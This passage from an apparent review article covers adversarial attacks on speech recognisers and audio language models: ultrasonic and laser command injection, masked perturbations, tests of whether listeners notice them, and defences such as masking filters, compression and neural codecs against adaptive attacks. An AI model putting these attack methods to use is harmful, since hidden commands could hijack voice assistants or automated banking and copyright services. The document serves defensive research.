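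The attacks probably carried over between systems because most of them compute similar spectra and have to cope with varied voices, rooms and speaking speeds. Abdullah and colleagues likewise argue in their 2020 survey that attacks on feature extraction depend less on the model than do attacks computed from a network's internal parameters. Mozilla's DeepSpeech is an apparent exception, because the 2019 study describes it as having no predefined signal processing. However, the DeepSpeech model that Carlini and Wagner attacked used MFCC-type features, so the 2019 result is weak evidence that the attack works without a spectral front-end.

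The evidence about listeners is also weak. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues ran no listening test and relied on general findings about hearing. They warn on their demonstration page that the commands become understandable as soon as a listener knows the text. They also argue that the added high tones could mask the speech, but high tones mask lower ones relatively poorly, so they are more likely to annoy or distract a listener.

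Both studies are now old. Current recognisers still use log Mel features, but how much distortion they tolerate depends on their training, so we can't infer it from success on systems from 2016 or 2019.

### Detecting noise-like commands

Carlini and colleagues tested a simple defence that slightly damages every recording before recognition. Their altered commands were close to the limit of what the recogniser could understand, so the damage affected them more than it affected normal speech. Randomly removing 8 per cent of the samples cut the share of altered sentences that Google's recogniser transcribed correctly from 41.7 to 26.6 per cent, while accuracy on normal speech fell by about one point. Removing 20 per cent cut the share to 7.5 per cent, but accuracy on normal speech fell by 14 points.

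They also trained a classifier to distinguish altered commands from normal speech. It caught 99.8 per cent of the black-box commands but only 69 per cent of the white-box commands, which were not in its training data. It wrongly rejected 0.2 per cent of normal commands. They did not test either defence against an adaptive attack.

Many recognisers already use a detector that finds speech and skips silence and noise, but this detector is unlikely to block such commands. When Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues ran a standard detector on 36 altered recordings, it located the speech in all of them.

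### A voice created inside the microphone

People can hear the attacks described so far, though they may not recognise them as speech. They hear nothing in an ultrasound attack, because the voice first appears in the microphone's electrical signal.

An ideal microphone produces a voltage proportional to the sound pressure s. A real microphone and its amplifier also respond slightly to the square of the pressure, so the output is roughly As + Bs², where A and B depend on the hardware. Squaring the sum of two tones produces new tones at the sum and difference of their frequencies, because 2 cos(a) cos(b) = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b). If tones of 30,000 and 31,000 Hz arrive together, the output includes a new tone at 1,000 Hz. A filter removes the ultrasound but lets this tone through. Ultrasound whose strength follows the wave of a recorded voice produces a copy of the voice in the same way.

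Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, tested inaudible commands on 16 types of device and seven recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa. Nearly all the combinations accepted them. The maximum distance at which the commands worked ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres and depended heavily on the hardware. Siri recognised commands from 175 centimetres on an iPhone 4s but only from 4 centimetres on an iPhone 6s. Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, reported success in every attempt on an Android phone at 3 metres and in 80 per cent of attempts on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, sent ultrasonic commands through solid materials, so the commands did not need a clear path through the air.

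Light can also make a microphone produce a signal as if it had picked up a voice. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Light Commands* by varying the brightness of a laser beam in step with a recorded voice and aiming it at a device's microphone opening.

To find out why, they opened a microphone and aimed the laser at its parts separately. Light on the electronic chip produced a strong signal, which disappeared when they covered the chip with opaque resin. This suggests the light generated a current in the chip. Light on the diaphragm, the thin membrane that normally moves with sound, still produced a signal. They think the light made the membrane vibrate.

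All 17 devices that Sugawara and colleagues tested accepted commands sent by light. Two smart speakers did so from the far end of a 110-metre corridor. In another test, the researchers controlled a smart speaker through a closed double-glazed window from a tower 75 metres away. The attack needs careful aim and a direct line of sight.

### Why a better front-end would not help

The signal contains an ordinary voice by the time it reaches the front-end. Zhang and colleagues compared the MFCCs of the word "Hey" before and after transmission, using a measure on which lower values mean a closer match. The distortion was 3.1 when they played the word normally and 7.6 when they sent it by ultrasound. They cite 8 as the usual limit for speech recognition.

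If someone played the resulting recording aloud, a listener would hear the command. A cochleagram would also show a voice, because a model of the ear processes only the recorded sound, whether or not anyone spoke in the room. Software can still look for traces of the attack. Zhang and colleagues noticed differences in the 500 to 1,000 Hz range and trained a detector that correctly classified all 14 test recordings. The test was very small, and every recording contained the phrase "Hey Siri". *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) also proposes detecting laser commands from traces they leave in the microphone signal.

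A device with several microphones could also compare their signals, since sound reaches all of them but a narrow laser beam reaches only one. The devices in the laser tests evidently did not require the signals to match. Sugawara and colleagues point out that an attacker could defeat this check with several lasers or a wide beam.

The more direct remedy is to stop the ultrasound or light before the microphone converts it into a speech signal. Zhang and colleagues found that the iPhone 6 Plus resisted ultrasonic commands well, so a suitable microphone design can help. An opaque barrier can block a direct beam of light while sound travels round it. Liu and colleagues propose adding ultrasonic interference that disrupts a hidden command without affecting normal speech.

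Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, designed a 3D-printed cover with small cavities that weaken sound between 16,000 and 40,000 Hz. They tested it on nine phones and smart speakers, including the iPhone 16 Pro and Pixel 8 Pro, all of which they list as vulnerable to three earlier ultrasonic attacks. The cover blocked these attacks in every case at the distances where earlier studies had found them effective. In a separate test, the devices still recognised all the ordinary commands. These were controlled laboratory tests, and Ning and colleagues checked the protection against lasers only with a laser pointer and light sensor.

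## How is it established that listeners ignore a perturbation?

Papers on speech attacks often call a perturbation "imperceptible", but they use the word for several claims, each of which needs its own listening test. Many papers also report a number such as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) instead of testing listeners. When researchers have questioned listeners more closely, the listeners have often noticed or understood more than would be expected from the numbers or earlier tests.

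### Four claims and their tests

| Claim | Test that fits it |
|---|---|
| Listeners cannot detect the change | Comparing the altered recording with the original |
| Listeners hear the change but think it harmless | Rating the quality or naturalness of one recording |
| Listeners still understand the original words | Writing down the words |
| Listeners cannot understand the hidden message | Choosing the message from a list |

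The simplest way to check whether listeners detect a perturbation is a same-or-different test, in which a listener hears two recordings and decides whether they are identical. Some pairs have to be identical, because people sometimes report differences that don't exist. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) therefore gave 35 listeners 30 pairs, nine of them identical.

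Listeners also differ in how sure they want to be before they report a difference. A forced choice reduces this problem because the listener has to pick one recording. When Qin and colleagues tested their masked perturbations for echoing rooms, listeners called the altered recording different from the original 71 per cent of the time. When listeners had to pick out the original, they were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

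A victim rarely has the original for comparison, so an attacker may only need a sound that seems normal. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) calls this weaker requirement plausibility and tests only that with online listeners.

Listeners' ability to understand the words is even weaker evidence that they ignore a perturbation. In *SirenAttack* (2019), listeners recognised 92.0 per cent of altered commands and 93.5 per cent of unaltered ones, but 38.5 per cent of the listeners found the altered recordings a little noisy and 10.5 per cent found them noisy.

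To test whether listeners notice hidden messages, *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) asked 25 people per recording whether they heard anything abnormal, then whether they heard any words, then which of eight phrases the recording contained. For five of the six recordings, one or two people chose the right phrase, fewer than the roughly three expected from guessing. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) gave 25 people five types of question, some of which had them judge single recordings, compare pairs or transcribe what they heard.

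The results of even a well-chosen test have to be compared with the score expected from guessing. *GhostWord* (2026) put a perturbation in one word of each recording and asked 20 listeners to pick that word from three, or answer "None". They were right 42.4 per cent of the time, which the paper describes as only modestly above guessing. But guessing among the four answers would give 25 per cent, and less if listeners who heard nothing odd answered "None". With 1,000 answers, luck can't plausibly explain the gap, so listeners must have located many of the perturbations.

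### Numbers in place of listeners

Listening tests take time and money, so researchers often use calculated measures instead:

- **Relative peak level** is 20 × log10(largest sample of the perturbation / largest sample of the recording), ignoring signs. A more negative value means a quieter perturbation.
- **Segmental SNR** is the average of the SNRs, in decibels, of many short frames. Software commonly limits each frame to between −10 and 35 dB, so that silent frames don't dominate.
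- **PESQ** (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) compares the altered recording with the original using a simple model of loudness. Scores run from about −0.5 to 4.5, and higher is better. Engineers developed it for telephone speech.

The first two can mislead even in a simple case. Suppose a recording consists of a one-second tone at 1,000 Hz and 70 dB, standing in for a vowel, followed by a one-second pause with room noise at 20 dB. An attacker adds a one-second tone at 43 dB. The hearing thresholds below come from the masking formulas that Qin and colleagues used.

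| Added tone | SNR | Relative peak | Segmental SNR | Hearing threshold | Audible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,170 Hz, during the vowel | 27 dB | −27 dB | 31 dB | 46 dB | No |
| 3,000 Hz, during the vowel | 27 dB | −27 dB | 31 dB | −5 dB | Yes |
| 1,170 Hz, in the pause | 27 dB | −27 dB | 12.5 dB | 3 dB, slightly more with the room noise | Yes |

SNR and relative peak level are the same in all three cases. Segmental SNR is lower for the tone in the pause, because it compares the perturbation with the sound at that moment. But it ignores frequency, so it doesn't distinguish the inaudible tone at 1,170 Hz from the obvious one at 3,000 Hz.

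PESQ takes account of both time and frequency, so it should be a better measure. Nafez and colleagues calculated it for about four hours of their altered Polish speech, at an SNR of 27 dB, and got 3.0, which they describe as fair to good. They attribute the lost quality mainly to a steady hiss in the silence between words. Intelligibility, measured separately, was 0.97 out of 1, which is compatible with the PESQ score because a hiss between words leaves the words clear.

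Measures based on hearing can also do badly. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, had 200 volunteers judge which of two altered music clips sounded closer to the original. They calculated how well each measure's rankings matched the volunteers' judgements, with 1 for perfect agreement. SNR scored 0.26, a measure built on a model of hearing scored 0.31, and the best existing measure scored 0.44. The alterations included random noise and changes of pitch and speed, but no computed attacks. SNR was bound to do badly on changes of pitch, because they alter the whole wave.

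Another option is a neural network trained to predict listeners' ratings, but an attacker can fool that too. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) degraded 30 clear recordings while keeping their scores from UTMOS, a popular network of this type, close to the original. Random noise lowered the scores, as it should. A good score from such a network is therefore weak evidence that listeners ignore a perturbation if the attacker used the same network to design it.

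### Testing the accepted limit

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested whether perturbations that stay within the usual numerical limit also go unnoticed by listeners. They attacked a small recogniser of commands such as "yes" and "stop". Each perturbation had to work on any recording of a given command, which requires a louder perturbation than attacking a single recording. Even so, the relative peak level averaged below −40 dB for every spoken command, and earlier papers had treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable.

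The results changed when *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* measured the background before and after the word separately and used average levels instead of peaks. In about half the recordings, the perturbation was then less than 20 dB below the background. The paper's page of listening examples, which has the same title, includes a perturbation that measures −35 dB by the usual method and −8 dB by the new one.

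Eighteen people each listened to 12 recordings, named the command and rated how natural it sounded from 1 to 5. They made 13 mistakes in 216 recordings, nine of them on unaltered speech. But they rated 65.5 per cent of the unaltered recordings 4 or 5, compared with 33 per cent of the altered ones.

Each person then did six ABX trials, in which they heard the original and the altered recording in either order, then heard one of them again and had to say which it was. Vadillo and Santana gave each listener recordings at only one level (quiet, medium or loud), with 36 trials at each level. Listeners were right in 97.2 per cent of trials with quiet recordings, 91.7 per cent with medium ones and 55.6 per cent with loud ones.

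Vadillo and Santana conclude that people could not tell the loud recordings apart, but 36 trials are too few to support that, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 38 to 72 per cent. Listeners noticed the perturbation in quiet recordings because it had the same strength in every recording and was therefore louder relative to quiet speech. The conventional measure also reflects this difference, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the −32 dB limit than against the measure itself.

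UPV/EHU's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (2021) reports that a later version of the study had 36 participants and also found the usual measures unreliable. Vadillo told the university that different types of audio would probably need different measures.

### Easier questions about hidden speech

Michael Lepori and Chaz Firestone re-examined the claim that people hear noise-like commands as meaningless. Earlier studies, such as that of Carlini and colleagues, had asked people to write down what they heard. This test is hard because a listener who catches half a phrase may write nothing. Lepori and Firestone instead gave people two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

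| Task | Listeners | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the speech from a clip and the same clip played backwards | 56 | 70.6% |
| Decide whether a single clip is speech | 83 | 62.2% |
| Choose the next word of a familiar phrase | 70 | 67.6% |
| The same, with the choices shown only after the clip | 77 | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 80 | 64.6% |

People had to understand nearly every word to answer sums such as "six minus two". Someone who understood only "minus" might have guessed the smaller answer, but listeners were right 67.8 per cent of the time even on sums where that kind of guess would have been wrong.

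If people either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 67.6 per cent means that they knew it about 35 per cent of the time. So they understood a good deal of speech that earlier work had described as unintelligible, though far less than they would have understood of normal speech. This may overstate how well people understand such commands in general, because the phrases with a missing word were the 20 that listeners had found easiest to classify as speech.

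In ordinary life, listeners have no list of answers to choose from. Still, a person who recognises a strange noise as speech may suspect an attack without understanding a word. The results of these experiments don't apply to faint perturbations added to normal speech, which may contain nothing for a listener to decode.

### Conditions that tests leave out

Playback level affects both masking and whether a faint hiss exceeds the threshold in quiet, but online participants usually choose their own volume and equipment. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) recruited 15 audio researchers and recommended headphones, but did not enforce their use. A laptop loudspeaker in a noisy room could hide a perturbation that would be audible through good headphones. For this reason, *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*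 argues that claims of imperceptibility need to be tested in a soundproof room with controlled headphones.

Hearing loss probably helps the attacker. Damage to the outer hair cells raises hearing thresholds and broadens the ear's tuning, so people with this damage may miss perturbations that listeners with normal hearing detect.

Inattention also helps the attacker. Participants in a same-or-different test know that there may be a difference, and the 35 listeners mentioned above could replay each pair as often as they liked. Someone half-listening to a video has neither advantage. Researchers need alert listeners with good equipment and the original recording to show that a change is undetectable, but they need listeners who have had no warning to find out whether a victim would notice it. In most of the tests described here, researchers told participants what to listen for.

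### Where the limit is set

An attack needs a limit on how much it may change the input. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) limited the change d(n) to each sample of the waveform, so that |d(n)| ≤ ε. Their network takes a cochleagram as input, but they computed the attack through the cochleagram stage back to the waveform, so every altered input was a real sound. This type of limit does not account for masking, and Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that successful attacks under it are often audible.

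An attacker who edits the spectrogram directly can create one that no sound would produce. For example, if the first and third of Whisper's overlapping windows are silent, samples 0 to 719 are all zero. The second window covers samples 160 to 559, so it must be silent too. No sound can therefore produce a loud column between two silent ones, and a recogniser's mistake on such a spectrogram does not show that a recording could fool it.

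Turning an edited spectrogram back into sound doesn't fully solve this problem, because the new sound's features may differ from the edited ones. Huang and Toda point out that a network trained to generate clean speech might turn even a heavily altered Mel spectrogram into clean speech.

A limit on how much a perturbation can change log Mel values also matches hearing poorly. It could rule out a masked tone that listeners can't hear, yet allow a click to be turned into a hiss within a single window.

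Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, let the attacker set only one gain per Mel band, constant over time, much like the effect of a different microphone. With just 64 or 128 gains to adjust, the attack still sharply reduced accuracy on spoken keywords, everyday sounds and musical notes. The researchers published listening examples but ran no listening test, and they call for one like Vadillo and Santana's.

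A limit on changes to the cochleagram could follow hearing more closely if the underlying model includes masking, because masked sound would barely change the cochleagram. But some altered cochleagrams match no real sound, and any errors in the model would carry over to the limit. Allowing the same numerical change to the features of two front-ends would not compare them fairly, because the numbers mean different things. A fair comparison needs the same limit on the sound wave, or perturbations that listeners find equally hard to hear.

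The choice of limit can also make a defence look better than it is. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a speech network's learned features and used a second network to turn them back into sound. They compared this attack with waveform attacks, tuning all of them to meet the same minimum quality scores. Training the small version of Whisper on altered recordings cut the WER under a standard waveform attack from 61.06 to 8.69 per cent, but under the feature attack it cut the WER only from 75.43 to 71.26 per cent.

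UTMOS supplied one of those quality scores, so the listening test matters more. Ten people judged 86 per cent of pairs indistinguishable and found no noticeable distortion in 92 per cent of altered recordings heard alone. Their transcripts had a WER of 5.47 per cent, so the words were clearly intelligible. The evidence that the change was undetectable is weaker, because every pair contained one original and one altered recording. Without identical pairs for comparison, the test could not show whether listeners tended to answer "same" regardless of what they heard.

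## Does removing inaudible sound protect a recogniser?

If a recogniser removes all inaudible sound before its network receives the features, an attacker has to make audible changes. In tests, removing only the inaudible sound made attacks noisier but did not stop them. Also removing or distorting audible detail gave stronger protection but made the recogniser less accurate on ordinary speech. Several defences of this kind became much less effective once the attacker took them into account.

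### A filter based on masking

In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) built the idea into Kaldi, a toolkit that some of them had earlier attacked with masked perturbations. They aimed to make successful attacks plainly audible and did not expect to prevent every attack.

Dompteur splits a recording into short windows and calculates the masking threshold at each frequency with the MPEG-1 model. It then keeps or deletes each component of the spectrum by a simple rule:

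M(n,k) = 0 if S(n,k) ≤ H(n,k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise

S is the level of the sound in window n at frequency k, H is the threshold there, and Φ is a margin in decibels. Dompteur multiplies the spectrum by M. At Φ = 0, it deletes only sound that is inaudible according to the model. With a positive margin, it also deletes faint sounds that people can hear.

In the earlier example, a 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz raises the threshold at 1,170 Hz to 46 dB. At Φ = 0, the filter deletes a 40 dB sound at 1,170 Hz but keeps a 47 dB one. At Φ = 12, a sound at that frequency has to exceed 58 dB to pass. Any sound that passes keeps its full strength, so at Φ = 0 an attacker only has to make the sound slightly louder than the threshold.

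A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, where speech has little useful energy. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained Kaldi from scratch on about 81 hours of filtered speech, so that the network never learned from the deleted parts. They trained three networks for each setting and reported the best.

On 333 test sentences, ordinary Kaldi had a word error rate (WER) of 5.90 per cent. The frequency limits alone improved this to 5.55. Adding the masking filter at Φ = 0, which removes only sound people cannot hear, brought the WER to 6.10, just 0.20 points above ordinary Kaldi. At Φ = 14, the filter also removes audible sound up to 14 dB above the threshold, and the WER was 7.83, about a third higher than ordinary Kaldi's.

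### Kaldi's use of inaudible sound

Eisenhofer and colleagues also tested each recogniser on the kind of speech it had not been trained on. The table shows the WER with and without the masking filter at Φ = 0.

| Recogniser | Unfiltered speech | Filtered speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi | 5.90% | 8.74% |
| Trained with the masking filter | 6.20% | 6.50% |
| Trained with the masking filter and frequency limits | 6.33% | 6.10% |

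Removing inaudible sound from the input increased ordinary Kaldi's errors by almost half, so its network had been using that sound. The networks trained on filtered speech had learned to work from the audible part and did about equally well with or without the rest.

Most of the inaudible sound that Kaldi had been using was unnecessary, since a network trained without it reached an error rate of 6.50 per cent on the same filtered speech. Some of the rise to 8.74 per cent may also have come from the unfamiliar gaps that the filter leaves in the spectrum. Such gaps probably caused many of the errors in Abdullah and colleagues' tests too. Either way, the effect of removing the inaudible sound depended on how the network was trained.

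### Attacks that take the filter into account

Masked attacks designed for ordinary Kaldi never worked on Dompteur, because the filter deleted the perturbations. Eisenhofer and colleagues then built an adaptive white-box attack, calculating the adjustments through both filters. They tried to get 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, transcribed as "send secret financial report". For each recording, they tried four step sizes and kept the successful attack with the least noise.

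| Recogniser and attack | Successes out of 50 | Average segmental SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

At Φ = 0, where the filter removed only inaudible sound, every attack still succeeded. The perturbations were about 5 dB stronger than in the masked attacks on ordinary Kaldi, and only 2.4 dB stronger than in the attacks that ignored masking. The filter had large effects only once it removed audible sound too. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend setting Φ to at least 12 dB against an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Their main result is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise, but this figure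 compares the 37 masked attacks on Kaldi with only two successful attacks at Φ = 12.

The attack may have been weaker than it could be. When the filter deletes a component, the attack's calculation gives that component no influence on the transcript, so the attacker can't tell from it that making the component slightly louder would help. Larger steps can push a component over the threshold by chance. At Φ = 6, the attack succeeded on 10 recordings with the smallest step size and 43 with the largest, which suggests that the search often got stuck. A better search might succeed more often or with less noise, and Eisenhofer and colleagues call for new attack strategies.

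Narrowing the frequency range protected the recogniser much less than raising the margin did. With the masking filter off, the researchers tried six ranges on 20 recordings each. The segmental SNR of the successful attacks stayed between 7.3 and 8.5 dB, because the attacker moved the perturbation into the remaining range. However, the success rate fell to 11 out of 20 when the recogniser used only 300 to 3,000 Hz.

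In the listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of recordings on a scale from 0 to 100. They heard two sets of speech, two of music and two of birdsong. Each set contained the original, a deliberately noisy version, a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12. Differences between the six versions accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that attacks on Dompteur are clearly noticeable.

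That is convincing at Φ = 12, where the perturbation has more energy than the speech, but less certain at Φ = 0. The 77 per cent covers all six versions together, including the clean original and the deliberately noisy version, which were bound to get different ratings. Participants could also compare each version with the original.

### MP3 and speech compression

MP3 compression discards sound below the masking threshold, so it is a ready-made filter that needs no retraining. Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, tested it on a neural recogniser with log Mel features. They computed each perturbation in a single step on the features, turned the result back into sound and compressed it.

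MP3 compression to 24 kilobits per second, a low rate, cut the character error rate on perturbed speech from 62.2 to 57.4 per cent. The rate on the original speech was only 17.8 per cent, so most of the damage remained. Before compression, most of the perturbations had more energy than the speech, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks that people cannot hear. The same compression made ordinary noise more harmful, raising the error rate from 32.7 to 51.2 per cent when white noise was 10 dB below the speech.

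Compression can also help detect attacks. In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) flagged a recording if a small recogniser of spoken commands gave a different answer after compression. They tested 1,800 altered and 1,800 ordinary recordings. MP3 detected 70.7 per cent of the attacks, and Speex, a format designed for telephone speech, detected 88.5 per cent. A vote among six methods detected 91.2 per cent, and 93.5 per cent of the recordings it flagged were real attacks. Speex uses a model of the vocal tract, so its higher detection rate than MP3's suggests that preserving sounds a voice can produce was more useful here than removing sounds people wouldn't hear.

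Neither study tried an adaptive attack, although Carlini and Wagner had already made perturbations that survived MP3 compression. They ran the real compression when checking the transcript, but calculated each adjustment to the perturbation as if compression left the sound unchanged. Each adjustment was therefore inexact, but together they produced a working attack, with about 15 dB more distortion.

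### Rebuilding speech from fewer numbers

A recogniser can also reduce a recording to a compact description of the speech and make a new sound from that. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribed each recording before and after such a change and raised an alarm if the two transcripts differed too much. Two of their methods used descriptions related to hearing or speech:

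- **Mel rebuilding** computes a Mel spectrogram, then estimates the missing phase and fine frequency detail to produce a new wave.
- **Linear prediction** estimates each sample from the samples before it, x(n) = Σ a(k) x(n−k) + e(n). It keeps the weights a(k), which describe the shape of the vocal tract, and replaces the remainder e(n) with random noise.

The other three methods were filtering, rounding the samples to fewer levels, and lowering the sampling rate. All five worked well when the attack was not adapted to the defence. Mel rebuilding correctly sorted every recording in tests against Carlini and Wagner's attack and both attacks by Qin and colleagues, and 92 per cent in a test with an untargeted perturbation that works on any recording.

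For the adaptive attack, Hussain and colleagues looked for perturbations that made the recogniser output the attacker's phrase both before and after the audio was rebuilt. The table shows how loud these perturbations had to be, relative to the peak of the speech, for the detector to do no better than guessing.

| Method | Relative peak level of the perturbation |
|---|---|
| No defence | −45.3 dB |
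| Filtering | −44.1 dB |
| Fewer sample levels | −36.7 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | −32.7 dB |
| Linear prediction | −16.7 dB |
| Mel rebuilding | −15.1 dB |

This is good evidence that the last two methods force attackers to use much louder perturbations. Mel rebuilding still gave 95.5 per cent accuracy at −29.4 dB, a level that Hussain and colleagues consider fairly perceptible.

But removing inaudible sound probably isn't why Mel rebuilding works. The recogniser, DeepSpeech, computes Mel-based features anyway, so it would have discarded most of the same detail without the defence. Hussain and colleagues explain that estimating the phase and fine detail distorts the new sound, so its features differ from those of the original recording. This distortion disrupts the perturbation more than it disrupts the speech.

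*Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) provides further evidence for this explanation. Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues rebuilt speech from Mel spectrograms with neural networks and retrained the recogniser, DeepSpeech2, to cope with the result. Under a strong untargeted attack, rebuilding with one such network, MelGAN, lowered the WER only from 87.9 to 84.2 per cent. When they added random noise to the Mel spectrogram before rebuilding, the WER fell to 52.4 per cent. They call this Mel-domain noise flooding, a name taken from *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018), which had used random noise in selected frequency bands to detect attacks.

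A second network, which takes random noise as one of its inputs, gave a word error rate (WER) of 39.2 per cent without any flooding, so randomness seems to have protected the recogniser more than the loss of detail did. On clean speech, flooding with MelGAN raised the WER from 11.0 to 16.0 per cent.

Because the noise differs each time, an attacker who relies on a single run gets a misleading estimate of which adjustments help. When Mehlman and colleagues averaged over five runs, the WER under the adaptive attack rose from 52.4 to 63.3 per cent, still below the undefended figure. The noise also needed to suit the attack. Shaping it to match the frequencies of earlier perturbations lowered the WER from 64.0 to 52.4 per cent in this test. Against another attack, which limited the change to each sample, the WER was 65.6 per cent with shaped noise and only 25.8 per cent with plain noise.

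### Neural audio codecs

A neural audio codec is a pair of networks trained to compress sound and restore it. The first network turns a short stretch of sound into a list of numbers. The codec replaces that list with the closest entry in a fixed collection, called a codebook. Each additional codebook approximates the error left by the previous ones, so using more codebooks preserves more detail.

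Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, placed three neural codecs in front of the small "base" versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. An untargeted perturbation 60 dB below the peak of the speech raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.25 to 38.46 per cent. MP3 reduced this to 19.59 per cent, and Mimi, the best neural codec, reduced it to 8.94 per cent. The same kind of perturbation raised the error rate of wav2vec 2.0, which learns its first stage from raw samples, to only 10.06 per cent, but MP3 raised it further to 17.51 per cent.

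Those attacks ignored the codec. Prescott and colleagues next tried an adaptive attack that ran the codec but worked out adjustments as if the codec changed nothing, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with MP3. This attack probably searched badly for perturbations, which made neural codecs seem very robust. With the codec EnCodec in front of Whisper, it produced a WER of only 7.10 per cent, compared with 10.53 per cent when the attacker had ignored the codec, even though it took the codec into account and used perturbations five times as large.

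The search was poor because small changes to the sound usually leave the chosen codebook entry unchanged, then suddenly switch it to another. A second adaptive attack replaced this sudden switch with a gradual blend of nearby entries during the search, and Prescott and colleagues then tested the resulting perturbations on the real codec. These perturbations caused far more errors, especially with few or moderate numbers of codebooks. A moderate number had looked best under the first attacks, but that advantage largely disappeared. The study covers only untargeted attacks.

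Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, attacked language models that accept sound as input by changing the internal numbers of a codec, EnCodec, instead of the waveform. EnCodec then produced a perturbation mostly below 4,000 Hz, where compression formats preserve the most detail. In a test with spoken banking requests, 88 per cent of the attacks survived Opus, a common format for internet calls, at 128 kilobits per second. Ordinary waveform perturbations prepared for the same compression survived at most 26 per cent of the time. The new attack also survived MP3, which it had not been prepared for, but in this test it nearly always failed with AAC, another common format.

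The SNR was about 5.8 dB, so these perturbations had roughly a quarter of the energy of the speech, and listeners would probably notice them. The result fits the pattern in Dompteur, where an attacker who can't use the discarded part of the sound perturbs the part that remains.

Passing sound through a codec doesn't reliably remove inaudible perturbations either. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) attacked a spoken assistant that receives all its input through a Mimi-type codec. Their perturbations stayed below the calculated masking threshold but still forced a chosen response in 91.7 per cent of trials.

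Their defence leaves the inaudible sound in place and trains the system to ignore it. During training, they add random noise shaped like the masking threshold, add noise to the codec's internal values, and penalise the system if its response changes. Forced responses fell to 8.3 per cent even when the attacker knew the defence, while the WER rose only from 7.4 to 7.7 per cent. When the system was trained with ordinary random noise instead, the attack still succeeded in 41.5 per cent of trials.

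This is a better trade-off than Dompteur's, but the attacker had to stay below the threshold, whereas Dompteur's attackers could be as loud as they liked. Shamsaie and Modarressi also calculated adjustments as if the codebook step changed nothing, a shortcut that proved weak in Prescott and colleagues' tests. The attack using this shortcut defeated the undefended assistant, but the 8.3 per cent may still be too low.

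### Audible attacks that nobody questions

Forcing an attack into the audible range, as the defence by Eisenhofer and colleagues does, helps only if someone hears the attack and becomes suspicious. They accept that an attacker can always replace a recording with a spoken command, which no filter should remove.

Often no person hears the audio that a service processes, so an audible hiss from an attack would make no difference. Roh and colleagues chose their test cases from automated services, such as telephone banking agents, systems that screen job interviews and software that checks uploaded music for copyright. In the copyright test, one model returned the attacker's intended verdict, "no copyright match", for all 45 pieces of music after Opus compression at 128 kilobits per second.

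A person who hears an attack may not suspect it. Hussain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Devil's Whisper, that hid commands in music and played them through loudspeakers to assistants from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They report that 98 per cent of the commands succeeded. Someone who hears distortion in an unfamiliar song may blame the recording or the loudspeaker.

Dompteur was also less effective against attacks hidden in music. At Φ = 0, all 50 succeeded, with an average segmental SNR of 26.4 dB. The attack without masking on ordinary Kaldi had succeeded 45 times at 23.3 dB, so the filter did not force the attacker to add more noise. At Φ = 6, 45 attacks still worked, at 16.0 dB. The number fell to three only at Φ = 12. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that music varies more in level than speech, which raises the segmental SNR, and that the altered music sounds about as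 distorted as the altered speech.

The noise-like commands of Carlini and colleagues would probably pass through a masking filter too. They are loud, so the filter is unlikely to delete them, and a listener may mistake them for interference.

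## Do front-ends modelled on the ear make recognisers harder to fool?

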